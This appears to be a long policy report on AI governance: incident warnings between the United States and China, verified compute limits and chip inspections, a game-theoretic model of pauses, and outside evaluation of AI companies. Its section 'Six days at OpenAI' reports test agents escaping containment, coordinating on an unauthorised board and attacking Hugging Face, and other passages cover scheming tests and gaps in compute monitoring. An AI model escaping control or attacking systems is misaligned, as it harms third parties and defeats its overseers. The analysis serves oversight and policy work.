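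By sending the warning, the United States reveals that one of its companies has a model that can break into a hospital's computers and failed to contain it. If the agent used a previously unknown flaw in common software, the hospital needs to know the flaw to fix it, but Chinese hackers could use it against American hospitals in the meantime. The United States could instead name only the affected program and ask its maker to fix it, which would better protect the secret but take longer to protect the hospital. Triolo thought the channel could be useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

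Neither country has to concede a right when they exchange these warnings. The United States claims a right to fly its aircraft off Hainan, but not a right to let a runaway AI agent enter a hospital's systems in Chengdu. By sending a warning, it would admit only a mistake, and China would not accept any American claim by reading it. This may be why Li, who strongly objects to the chip controls, also proposes that the two countries notify each other of major incidents.

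Sisson's list of possible incidents includes deliberate attacks using AI as well as research accidents. If an American spy agency's AI tool was meant only to copy files from a Chinese ministry but began deleting them, a warning to China could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But the United States would be treating the deletion as the incident and the spying as routine, and China could object, as it has to the surveillance flights. The governments could exclude espionage or write a reservation like the one of 2014, but they would then have no agreed way to explain the accidents most likely to look like attacks.

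Open-weight models create a further difficulty, mainly for China. An American company that runs a closed model on its own servers can see what its agents did and tell its government. But if someone in a third country downloads a Chinese model and it attacks an American hospital, the developer in Beijing may know nothing about it. If the United States asked through the channel, China could honestly answer that it has no information, and the United States would be unable to tell that answer from a refusal.

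## Proposals for a verified limit on AI development

To limit AI development, governments would have to do more than warn each other about accidents. They would have to stop training stronger models and let others check that they had stopped. Neither the United States nor China has agreed to this, but researchers have worked out in some detail what it would involve.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a draft treaty for a verified limit on AI development. The researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to delay superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other countries to join, because if only those two stopped, another country could probably catch up within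 a couple of years. The researchers admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

The draft treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It bans new training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allows smaller runs without permission. The ban's threshold is fairly low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many operations to train. Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so Scher and colleagues chose to risk setting the limit too low rather than too high. Companies could keep using their existing models.

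Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If they ran at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, an owner who obeyed this rule could evade the requirement for approval in about a week, by performing 10²² operations, but would need about two years to perform the 10²⁴ operations that would break the ban.

### Counting chips and checking their work

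Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Each government would declare its data centres, and inspectors would count the chips in them and install cameras to make sure none left. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think such inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them. Chips that report their own location would need better protection against tampering. New chips are easier to track than old ones because they come from a few factories. To find chips already sold, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers' tips. They don't think declarations are enough, since each country will assume the other is hiding some chips.

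A count shows how many chips a country has and where they are, which its armed forces may want to keep secret. It does not show how the chips have been used. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check this, called compute accounting. The data centre logs every job, inspectors confirm that the log is accurate, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to complete a banned run.

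To enforce the draft treaty's limit, the log would have to be nearly complete. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run of 10²⁴ operations at half speed takes about 280,000 chip-hours. Inspectors who accounted for 95 per cent of the month could not rule out a violation, because the remaining 360,000 chip-hours would be enough for such a run. If ten such data centres each left 1 per cent of their chip-hours unexplained, the total would be enough for two banned runs. The operators would have to split each run among several sites, which Scher and Thiergart expected to become easier.

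Inspectors could test the log by rerunning some of the jobs. If a job gives the same result with the same amount of computing, the entry is probably genuine. But the inspectors would need the code and data, which may be a company's or government's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart propose rerunning the jobs in a data centre that both countries trust not to leak anything, though they call this "a tall order."

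Inspectors could also restrict training without looking at the code, by limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange a great deal of data, while a model that answers questions only has to send out text. Inspectors could, for example, put chips in groups of 128, with fast connections within each group and a very slow one to everything else. Scher and Thiergart thought this would probably take only minor changes to existing equipment. It would stop many groups from training one huge model together, but it would not enforce a limit of 10²⁴ operations, because 128 H100s could finish such a run in about three months. The groups would have to be much smaller, or inspectors would need another check.

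A secure processor next to each chip could help verify a limit on AI development. It would save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the operator's declared job, without showing the contents to anyone. An enclosure might destroy the chip if somebody tampered with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, but Patell and Guest warned in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) that the technology might still need several years. China's internet regulator objected to the idea of a remote shutdown function in the H20 chip, so it would probably not welcome an enclosure that can destroy a chip.

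In the 2025 Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded that governments could not yet verify rules about the computing done in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes needs special-purpose verification hardware in the data centres and a jointly verified data centre for the confidential checks. They deliberately made the problem hard, assuming that developers can train models across many small sites and that treaties may cover even secret military uses. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where they expected five years of work to improve verification only from "very limited" to "limited."

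Five years is a long time to wait for inspections when the leading country is perhaps seven months ahead. Scher and colleagues would start sooner by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and Thiergart note that more access can often make up for missing technology. But governments that wanted a limit early would then have to show each other more than those that waited for better equipment, which brings back the trade-off between transparency and security.

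### Monitoring research

Even if no one trained a larger model, researchers could find ways to do more with the same computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, close to the point where monitoring stops. Progress can also come in jumps, as it did with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which provided about two years' worth. The draft treaty therefore also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the limits harder to verify.

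Research is much harder to monitor than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Teams could therefore do similar work on clusters that the treaty leaves unmonitored. The later stages are harder for them, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and large tests need more chips. Scher suggests checking every training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods, so that a secret team could not use its discoveries on the biggest machines.

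Scher lists 28 measures, some of which governments could use now. They could interview researchers, gather intelligence and pay whistleblowers, as the American securities regulator has done since 2010 at a cost of more than $2 billion. These measures are feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. Inspectors could also work permanently inside the main AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors have worked at power plants since 1978. International search warrants would be more difficult. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

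An AI system could read a company's code and report only suspected violations, so the company would not have to show everything to foreign inspectors. The inspectors would still have to know that the system had been given all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations, visits and cameras | How many chips a site has | Usable now, with access | The size and location of a country's computing |
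| Logs of chip use, with some jobs run again | Whether a large training run took place | Needs a data centre both sides trust | Code and data, if that data centre leaks |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the groups cannot train one large model together | Minor changes to existing equipment | The layout of the site |
| Secure processors beside the chips | Whether each chip is doing its declared job | Needs years of development | Little, unless someone gets past the security |
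| Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Secret projects and banned research | Usable now | Researchers' contacts and other work |
| Automated code review | Banned research at declared companies | Needs development | Trade secrets, if the system reports too much |

The first four judgments in the table come mostly from Scher and Thiergart (2024), and the equipment may have improved since. The last two come from Scher (2026).

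None of these methods reliably finds a secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. It will get harder if AI systems take over most AI research, because a secret project will then need fewer people who might reveal it. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic because they think a project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Being able to make this kind of distinction has helped inspectors with other technologies. They may be right about an enormous final training run, but an experiment on eight chips seems hard to distinguish from civilian work.

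Scher warns that governments could also use the monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Foreign officials who interview a researcher about banned work may learn about a military contract too. Iraq had a similar problem because the officials who could answer questions about weapons also protected Saddam.

### Who gains from a freeze

Even if inspectors could check everything, China could still object that they would be protecting an American lead. The draft treaty sets the same ceiling for everyone, like the common upper limit that Japan proposed in place of the 5:5:3 ratio, but the ceiling applies only to new training. If an American company has a model trained with 10²⁶ operations and a Chinese company has one trained with 10²⁵, both can keep using them, but neither can train another above 10²⁴, so the Chinese company cannot match its rival's larger training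 run.

The United States would also have more chips to run its better models on. Even so, Scher and colleagues say that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI," presumably because American companies could no longer use their chips to extend it. An equal ceiling would therefore keep China from falling further behind and the United States from being overtaken. Its effect would be more equal if everyone had to retire models already above the ceiling, but the United States would then give up the most.

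Under a limit that openly freezes the gap between two rival countries, both stop advancing their AI where they are. The leader keeps its lead without paying to defend it. The follower also saves money and gets a safer world, but if it expects to catch up, it will want something more in return for stopping.

The leader could offer the follower benefits in return for agreeing to a limit. Scher and colleagues suggest giving members of an agreement security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Chips sent to the follower would be hard to take back and would help it cheat. Harack and colleagues say that such transfers work only if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. Access to models on the leader's servers is safer for the leader because it can end that access at any time, but this also makes the access worth less to the follower.

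The countries also have to agree on when the freeze ends, because this decides how long the lead lasts. Scher and colleagues would wait for several years of success in making AI systems do what people intend, wide agreement that the methods will work for superintelligence, and good controls on misuse. These conditions address the danger directly, but a leading country that wants to stay ahead could keep judging the evidence insufficient.

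*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a different weakness in each possible condition for ending a freeze. Everyone can tell when a fixed term has expired, but developers might spend its last months preparing to race again. If the freeze lasts until there have been no serious AI accidents for some time, somebody who wants it to continue could cause one. If it lasts until the countries set up a joint AI project, any country whose membership is essential can prolong the freeze by staying out.

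Finke recommends a five-year agreement under which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre so far. The fixed date would benefit the follower by stopping a temporary freeze from quietly becoming permanent, while the leader would benefit from having a say in the conditions. Finke expects a leader that is far ahead and worried about the risks to prefer conditions that track the danger closely, even if they are hard to verify and have little precedent.

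### How long a pause could hold

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled how long two rivals would choose to keep a pause. In the model, the follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for absorbing what the leader has already discovered. If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, catching up takes 12 months, because the follower has less to absorb as it gets closer.

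In a mutual pause, both countries stop developing AI, so the gap between them stays the same. But they keep adding chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating after a year therefore has more computing power than one that cheats from the first day, and it catches up sooner, in 8.61 months. If it starts after two years, it catches up in 5.74 months. The leader has until the follower catches up to respond, assuming it can restart its own programme at once.

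In Gan's main example, a country's payoff is C = 2.5 if both countries keep the pause and R = 1 if both race. It is T = 3.2 if the country advances secretly and the other does not respond, and S = 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. These payoffs account for the value of survival, the value of control over powerful AI, the risk of catastrophe and the costs of development. Without monitoring, each country would do better by advancing, whatever the other did.

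With monitoring, inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m findings per month. The chance that they discover it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the other country restarts and the cheater gets R instead of T. To make honesty pay at least as well as cheating, the countries need

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]/w.

The logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, the monitoring condition requires m to be at least 0.032, which means one finding every 31 months on average. The participation condition requires that monitoring cost neither country more than it gains from the pause. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and each gains C − R = 1.5, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only while the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level at month 18.9.

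| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24, the inspectors could still deter cheating, but they would cost so much that both countries would be better off racing, which is worth 1.

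Cheating is unprofitable under this monitoring, but it could well succeed. At the start of the pause, inspectors would have only a 32 per cent chance of discovering a secret programme in time. To cut the chance of a successful breakout to 10 per cent, they would need about 0.19 findings per month. That would lower each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. A government that thought a successful breakout would be a disaster might therefore refuse an agreement that passes both of Gan's tests.

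The pause could last longer, until month 31.8, if monitoring cost half as much, or until month 25.5 if the follower agreed to match the leader's safety research and inspectors verified this. But if the leader needed a month to restart, the pause would end at month 14.8, and if monitoring cost twice as much, it could never begin. Gan compares these figures with a five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

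The growth of computing power matters as much as the inspections. If computing power doubled every three months, the pause would end at month 10.9. If both countries stopped adding chips, the catch-up time would stop shrinking. An agreement that froze the number of chips could therefore last longer than one that froze only the models, though the follower would also have to accept having fewer chips.

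### Closer rivals and smaller shares

Equality helped Argentina and Brazil agree on terms, but in Gan's model, equality between rivals leaves less time to respond. A follower that is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much computing power as the leader. Deterring that follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the pause cannot begin at the original cost. It can begin at half that cost, because the required window falls to 3.45 months, which is less than the 4.4 months available.

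The main example may therefore be too optimistic about China. In that example, the follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion and does only as much research of its own as 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would produce. In another of Gan's cases, the follower's own research runs at 42 per cent of the leader's speed, which takes about 18 per cent of the leader's computing power, and the pause ends at month 2.5. Distillation and published research suggest that Chinese developers rely on diffusion, but nobody has measured how much.

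The model also links the dispute over shares to the cost of verification. In the main example, each country expects half the control over powerful AI if they race. Gan also tried giving the leader 0.6, which leaves the follower 0.4, and published the resulting dates without the payoffs. These follow from the paper's formulas:

C = 0.9(1 + 4 × 0.4) − 0.2 = 2.14

R = 0.6(1 + 4 × 0.4) − 0.8 = 0.76

T stays at 3.2 because a successful breakout still brings full control, and S stays at 0.6. The follower now gains 1.38 from the pause instead of 1.5, so monitoring is worth less to it. It also has more to gain from cheating, which raises the logarithm to 0.570. The required window becomes 0.570/(1.38/27), or about 11.2 months, and the pause ends near month 3. If the follower instead expects 0.55, the pause can last until month 25.7.

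Gan does not include benefit-sharing, but adding it could undo some of the damage. If the leader gives the follower a benefit worth 0.2 as long as both comply, the follower's C rises to 2.34 and the leader's falls from 2.86 to 2.66. The required window drops to about 8.3 months, and the pause lasts until about month 13. Sharing benefits can therefore reduce the need for inspections, provided the follower believes the leader will keep sharing them.

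These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The example also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to answer a secret American advance. If that window shrinks too, the pause could end at month 12.4. Finally, the example assumes that being overtaken during the pause is decisive in itself, although the leader in the simulation would still reach the final level of AI first.

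The monitoring cost includes money and effort but not the risk that inspectors learn military secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, that risk can prevent an agreement even when inspections require little money or effort. The true limit could therefore arrive earlier than any of these dates.

Katzke and Futerman would question these payoffs. They argue that two well-informed governments face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to racing and would race only if it expected the other to. Neither country would then want to cheat on a partner that kept its word, and inspections would only need to reassure both sides. In Gan's formula, T falls below C, removing the incentive to cheat, if a secret breakout by one country carries more than a 34 per cent risk of catastrophe, compared with the 20 per cent assumed in the example.

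But fear of AI can also weaken an agreement. When Gan uses the much higher risks from the paper's simulation, where a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter it from cheating. After six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough to make the leader's threat to restart believable, and the pause can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. An agreement would be in most danger if only the leader were afraid, since a less worried follower could cheat and expect no response.

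### Promises without a treaty

The United States could try to reassure its rivals without stopping AI development. Patell and Guest consider how it could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They want to make a frightened rival less likely to attack American AI projects before they succeed. Such a promise would limit only how the United States uses its lead in AI.

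A public promise is the simplest option. Breaking it would damage the country's reputation, but a government with overwhelming power might not care. Spending money to show good intentions does not help much, because an aggressive government would also gladly pay to avoid being attacked before it was ready. Patell and Guest prefer an escrow, in which the United States deposits assets. It loses them if it breaks the promise and otherwise gets them back. The deposit might have to be enormous, since dominating every rival could be worth so much. Even a sincere government can't promise much about what its successors will do, and American policy on chip exports has changed several times in four years.

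The United States could also build AI systems that refuse to help threaten other countries, or that lack the abilities to do so. Developers can't yet make such refusals reliable, and systems that were good only at ordinary science could still invent things with military uses. Rivals would have to verify that the known American systems were harmless and that no others existed. Patell and Guest note that ruling out other systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. A unilateral promise could therefore need much the same inspections as a treaty, though only the United States would have to open its data centres.

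However, the promise might not have to be fully convincing. Rivals do not know whether AI can give anyone decisive power, whether the United States will get that power first, or whether it would use that power against them. Patell and Guest think partial reassurance could be enough to keep a doubtful government from risking an attack. A government already sure of all three would need much stronger guarantees than the United States can now give.

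## Disclosure and outside testing among AI developers

AI companies argue about many of the same things as the American and Chinese governments, including who leads, who should slow down and who should write the rules. But the companies are subject to governments that can pass laws and courts that can order them to hand over records. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that 80 incidents at the company had shown a "loss of control," according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. So far, though, most of what outsiders have learned about the companies comes from arrangements the companies agreed to.

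Suppose a company claims that its models have never tried to evade its monitoring. The company can publish a report, but readers have to trust its choice of evidence. A rival can test the released models for signs of evasion but can't see what happened inside the company. If the company lets in an outside evaluator, the evaluator can read its internal logs, within limits the two agree on. An auditor with legal powers can demand logs that the company would rather withhold, if the law covers them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes confirming a developer's own assessment from applying independent methods. An evaluator who only confirms the developer's assessment may miss a danger that the developer never tested for.

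### Two rivals test each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic and OpenAI (2025) published the results on 27 August. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside the models so that they would not interfere with the tests.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as its own models or better, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially how readily they helped with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models were good at recognising gaps in their knowledge, but did less well when testers tried to trick them past their safeguards. They did especially well or especially badly on tests for scheming, depending on the test.

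Praise from a competitor is better evidence than praise from the developer, since Anthropic gained nothing commercially by calling o3 well behaved. But each company knew the other was about to publish too, so both had a reason to be tactful. The tests also covered only public models. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5, and customers were already using it although Anthropic hadn't tested it.

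Early that August, Anthropic had stopped OpenAI from using Claude for other purposes. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had used its coding tools before the release of GPT-5, and its terms bar customers from using Claude to build competing products. According to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic διακόπτει την πρόσβαση της OpenAI στα μοντέλα Claude*, OpenAI replied that comparing models was standard practice in the industry. Anthropic kept access open for evaluation and safety work, but this limit is hard to enforce, because an engineer who tests whether Claude will write a computer virus also learns how well it writes code. The transparency–security trade-off therefore exists between companies too, although their risks are mainly commercial.

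### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. About 95 per cent of them ran on an unreleased research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, so even an honest company could not have reported its role immediately.

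OpenAI then admitted two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. They had planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. There was so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

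OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report, which came out on 26 August. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. Evaluators who depend on developers' invitations have a reason to be cautious in their reports, and METR and Redwood admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redaction decisions.

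METR has nonetheless published findings unfavorable to a company. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe by automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey that gave little evidence of the overall risk. METR does not take payment for this work, although companies give it access to models and free use of them.

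### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a more permanent arrangement on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that capabilities should advance more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to check whether it followed its own safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access that day.

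The companies and the evaluators then argued about publication. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. The negotiators discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once and having staff watch them at work.

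On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but cannot veto publication, and that METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. On 16 November OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four organisations.

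| Evaluator | Subject | Limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | A narrow review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; staff whom OpenAI approves | Two reports, with redactions |
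| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Initially one training run | After redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models and staff | Nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Not specified in detail | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

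If an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning from the monitoring system, Apollo's terms allow it to publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If the relevant records are outside the agreed scope and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not what. Still, Apollo says OpenAI may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

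thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Such a check was the first task in Amodei's proposal. The assessors also can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. Korbak may hold a grudge, but he had been the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, and the published terms largely support his criticism. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

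Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, Anthropic can choose its examiner and end the examination, and it admits that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The first embedded evaluator it named was the consultancy Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic and will be paid by it, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported. More than 200 researchers signed a letter that sets out minimum conditions for such evaluations, including protection from retaliation, and argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

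Encryption and secure hardware can reduce the conflict over secrets in some kinds of test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an experiment by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Google. The two organizations first approved the test code. AVERI's questions and the weights of a Gemini model were then encrypted and sent to a protected part of Google's computers, where the hardware confirmed that it was running the approved code. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Google could not train on the questions, and AVERI never saw the weights. But AVERI reported its results to Google confidentially, and nobody published a safety score. The method also suits a fixed list of questions better than an investigation into who ignored a warning.

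### Who should slow down

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. It had earlier promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under the new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic has a reasonable argument for this change. If it paused while a less careful company was a month behind, that company might build the dangerous model instead.

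But if every developer adopted this policy, nobody would pause in a close race. If Anthropic considered three months a significant lead and was two months ahead, it would keep going, and so would the company behind it. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, close races are also the most dangerous.

It would be hard for an outsider to tell whether Anthropic was keeping to the policy. An evaluator inside Anthropic can judge its safeguards, but to judge its lead, the evaluator must also know what its competitors have not released. METR comes closest to having this knowledge. According to METR, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models for a report published in May. METR says the companies could decide which nonpublic evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. Since October, however, METR's team at Anthropic has worked separately even from METR colleagues on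 other Anthropic projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for METR to tell which company is ahead.

Amodei's September essay called for a slowdown that did not depend on one company's lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and that Amodei should not be the one to set the pace. Even if Amodei is sincere, other companies could distrust an equal slowdown for the same reason China distrusts an equal pause.

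Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together. He argued that developers already have strong reasons to fix their models' behaviour because customers will not buy dangerous products, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. This incentive works best for dangers that customers face and can recognise. It applies less well to the attack on Hugging Face, which was not using the agents that attacked it. OpenAI had not put most of those agents on sale.

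Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right," but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents in an internal test.

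Smaller companies worry more about who writes the rules. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the Canadian company Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write them under a waiver from competition law, as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported. Developers of open models have a particular reason to worry. If a shared standard required companies to be able to withdraw a model after finding a serious flaw, OpenAI could comply by switching off its servers, but a developer that had published the model's weights could not. The leading closed companies might sincerely want this rule for safety and also benefit from it.

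The usual reply is that a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company makes it, and that some mistakes cannot be undone once a model's weights are released. Rules could exempt models below a certain level of capability, which would spare most small developers but not an open-weight developer that reached the frontier.

### What rivals may agree on

American competition law limits what companies can promise each other. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. A federal law on joint research only partly protects such cooperation. In December 2024, the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. It accepted comments on a replacement until May 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety”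 Cartel*.

Companies have more freedom to exchange warnings. American competition authorities said in a 2014 statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems if companies left out matters such as prices, output and strategic plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls this a useful model for AI safety, but says it does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. OpenAI could therefore probably tell Google and Anthropic how its agents had escaped. An agreement among the three companies to release nothing new until March would carry a much larger legal risk.

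Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reported that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been discussing safety for weeks and did not need a waiver. Both may be right, since Lehane was talking about safety discussions and Amodei also wanted limits on the rate of progress. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

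Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that existing law protects them. Cooperation on safety can also limit improvement. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner engines and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies that set a common safety standard could likewise do no more than it requires.

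These limits make it hard for the companies to solve their commitment problem on their own. Each might slow down if it were sure the others would too, and embedded evaluators could help to check. But without a waiver, or a law that imposes the same limit on all of them, the companies may have no lawful agreement for the evaluators to verify.

### Promises and legal duties

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but it has no legal force and does not specify how evaluators should work. OpenAI described its November arrangements as support for its commitments under the accord. That may be right, because the accord's vague commitment to evaluation is easier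 to meet than Altman's promise of employee-like access.

Governments have also begun to impose duties on AI developers. Illinois has passed a law on outside audits. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

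In July 2025, Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act. Meta must still obey the act, and by refusing the code it gave up only one way of showing that it does. The Commission can ask for evidence whether or not Meta considers the rules fair. Japan, by contrast, had no treaty obligation to describe its battleships when it refused to do so in 1938.

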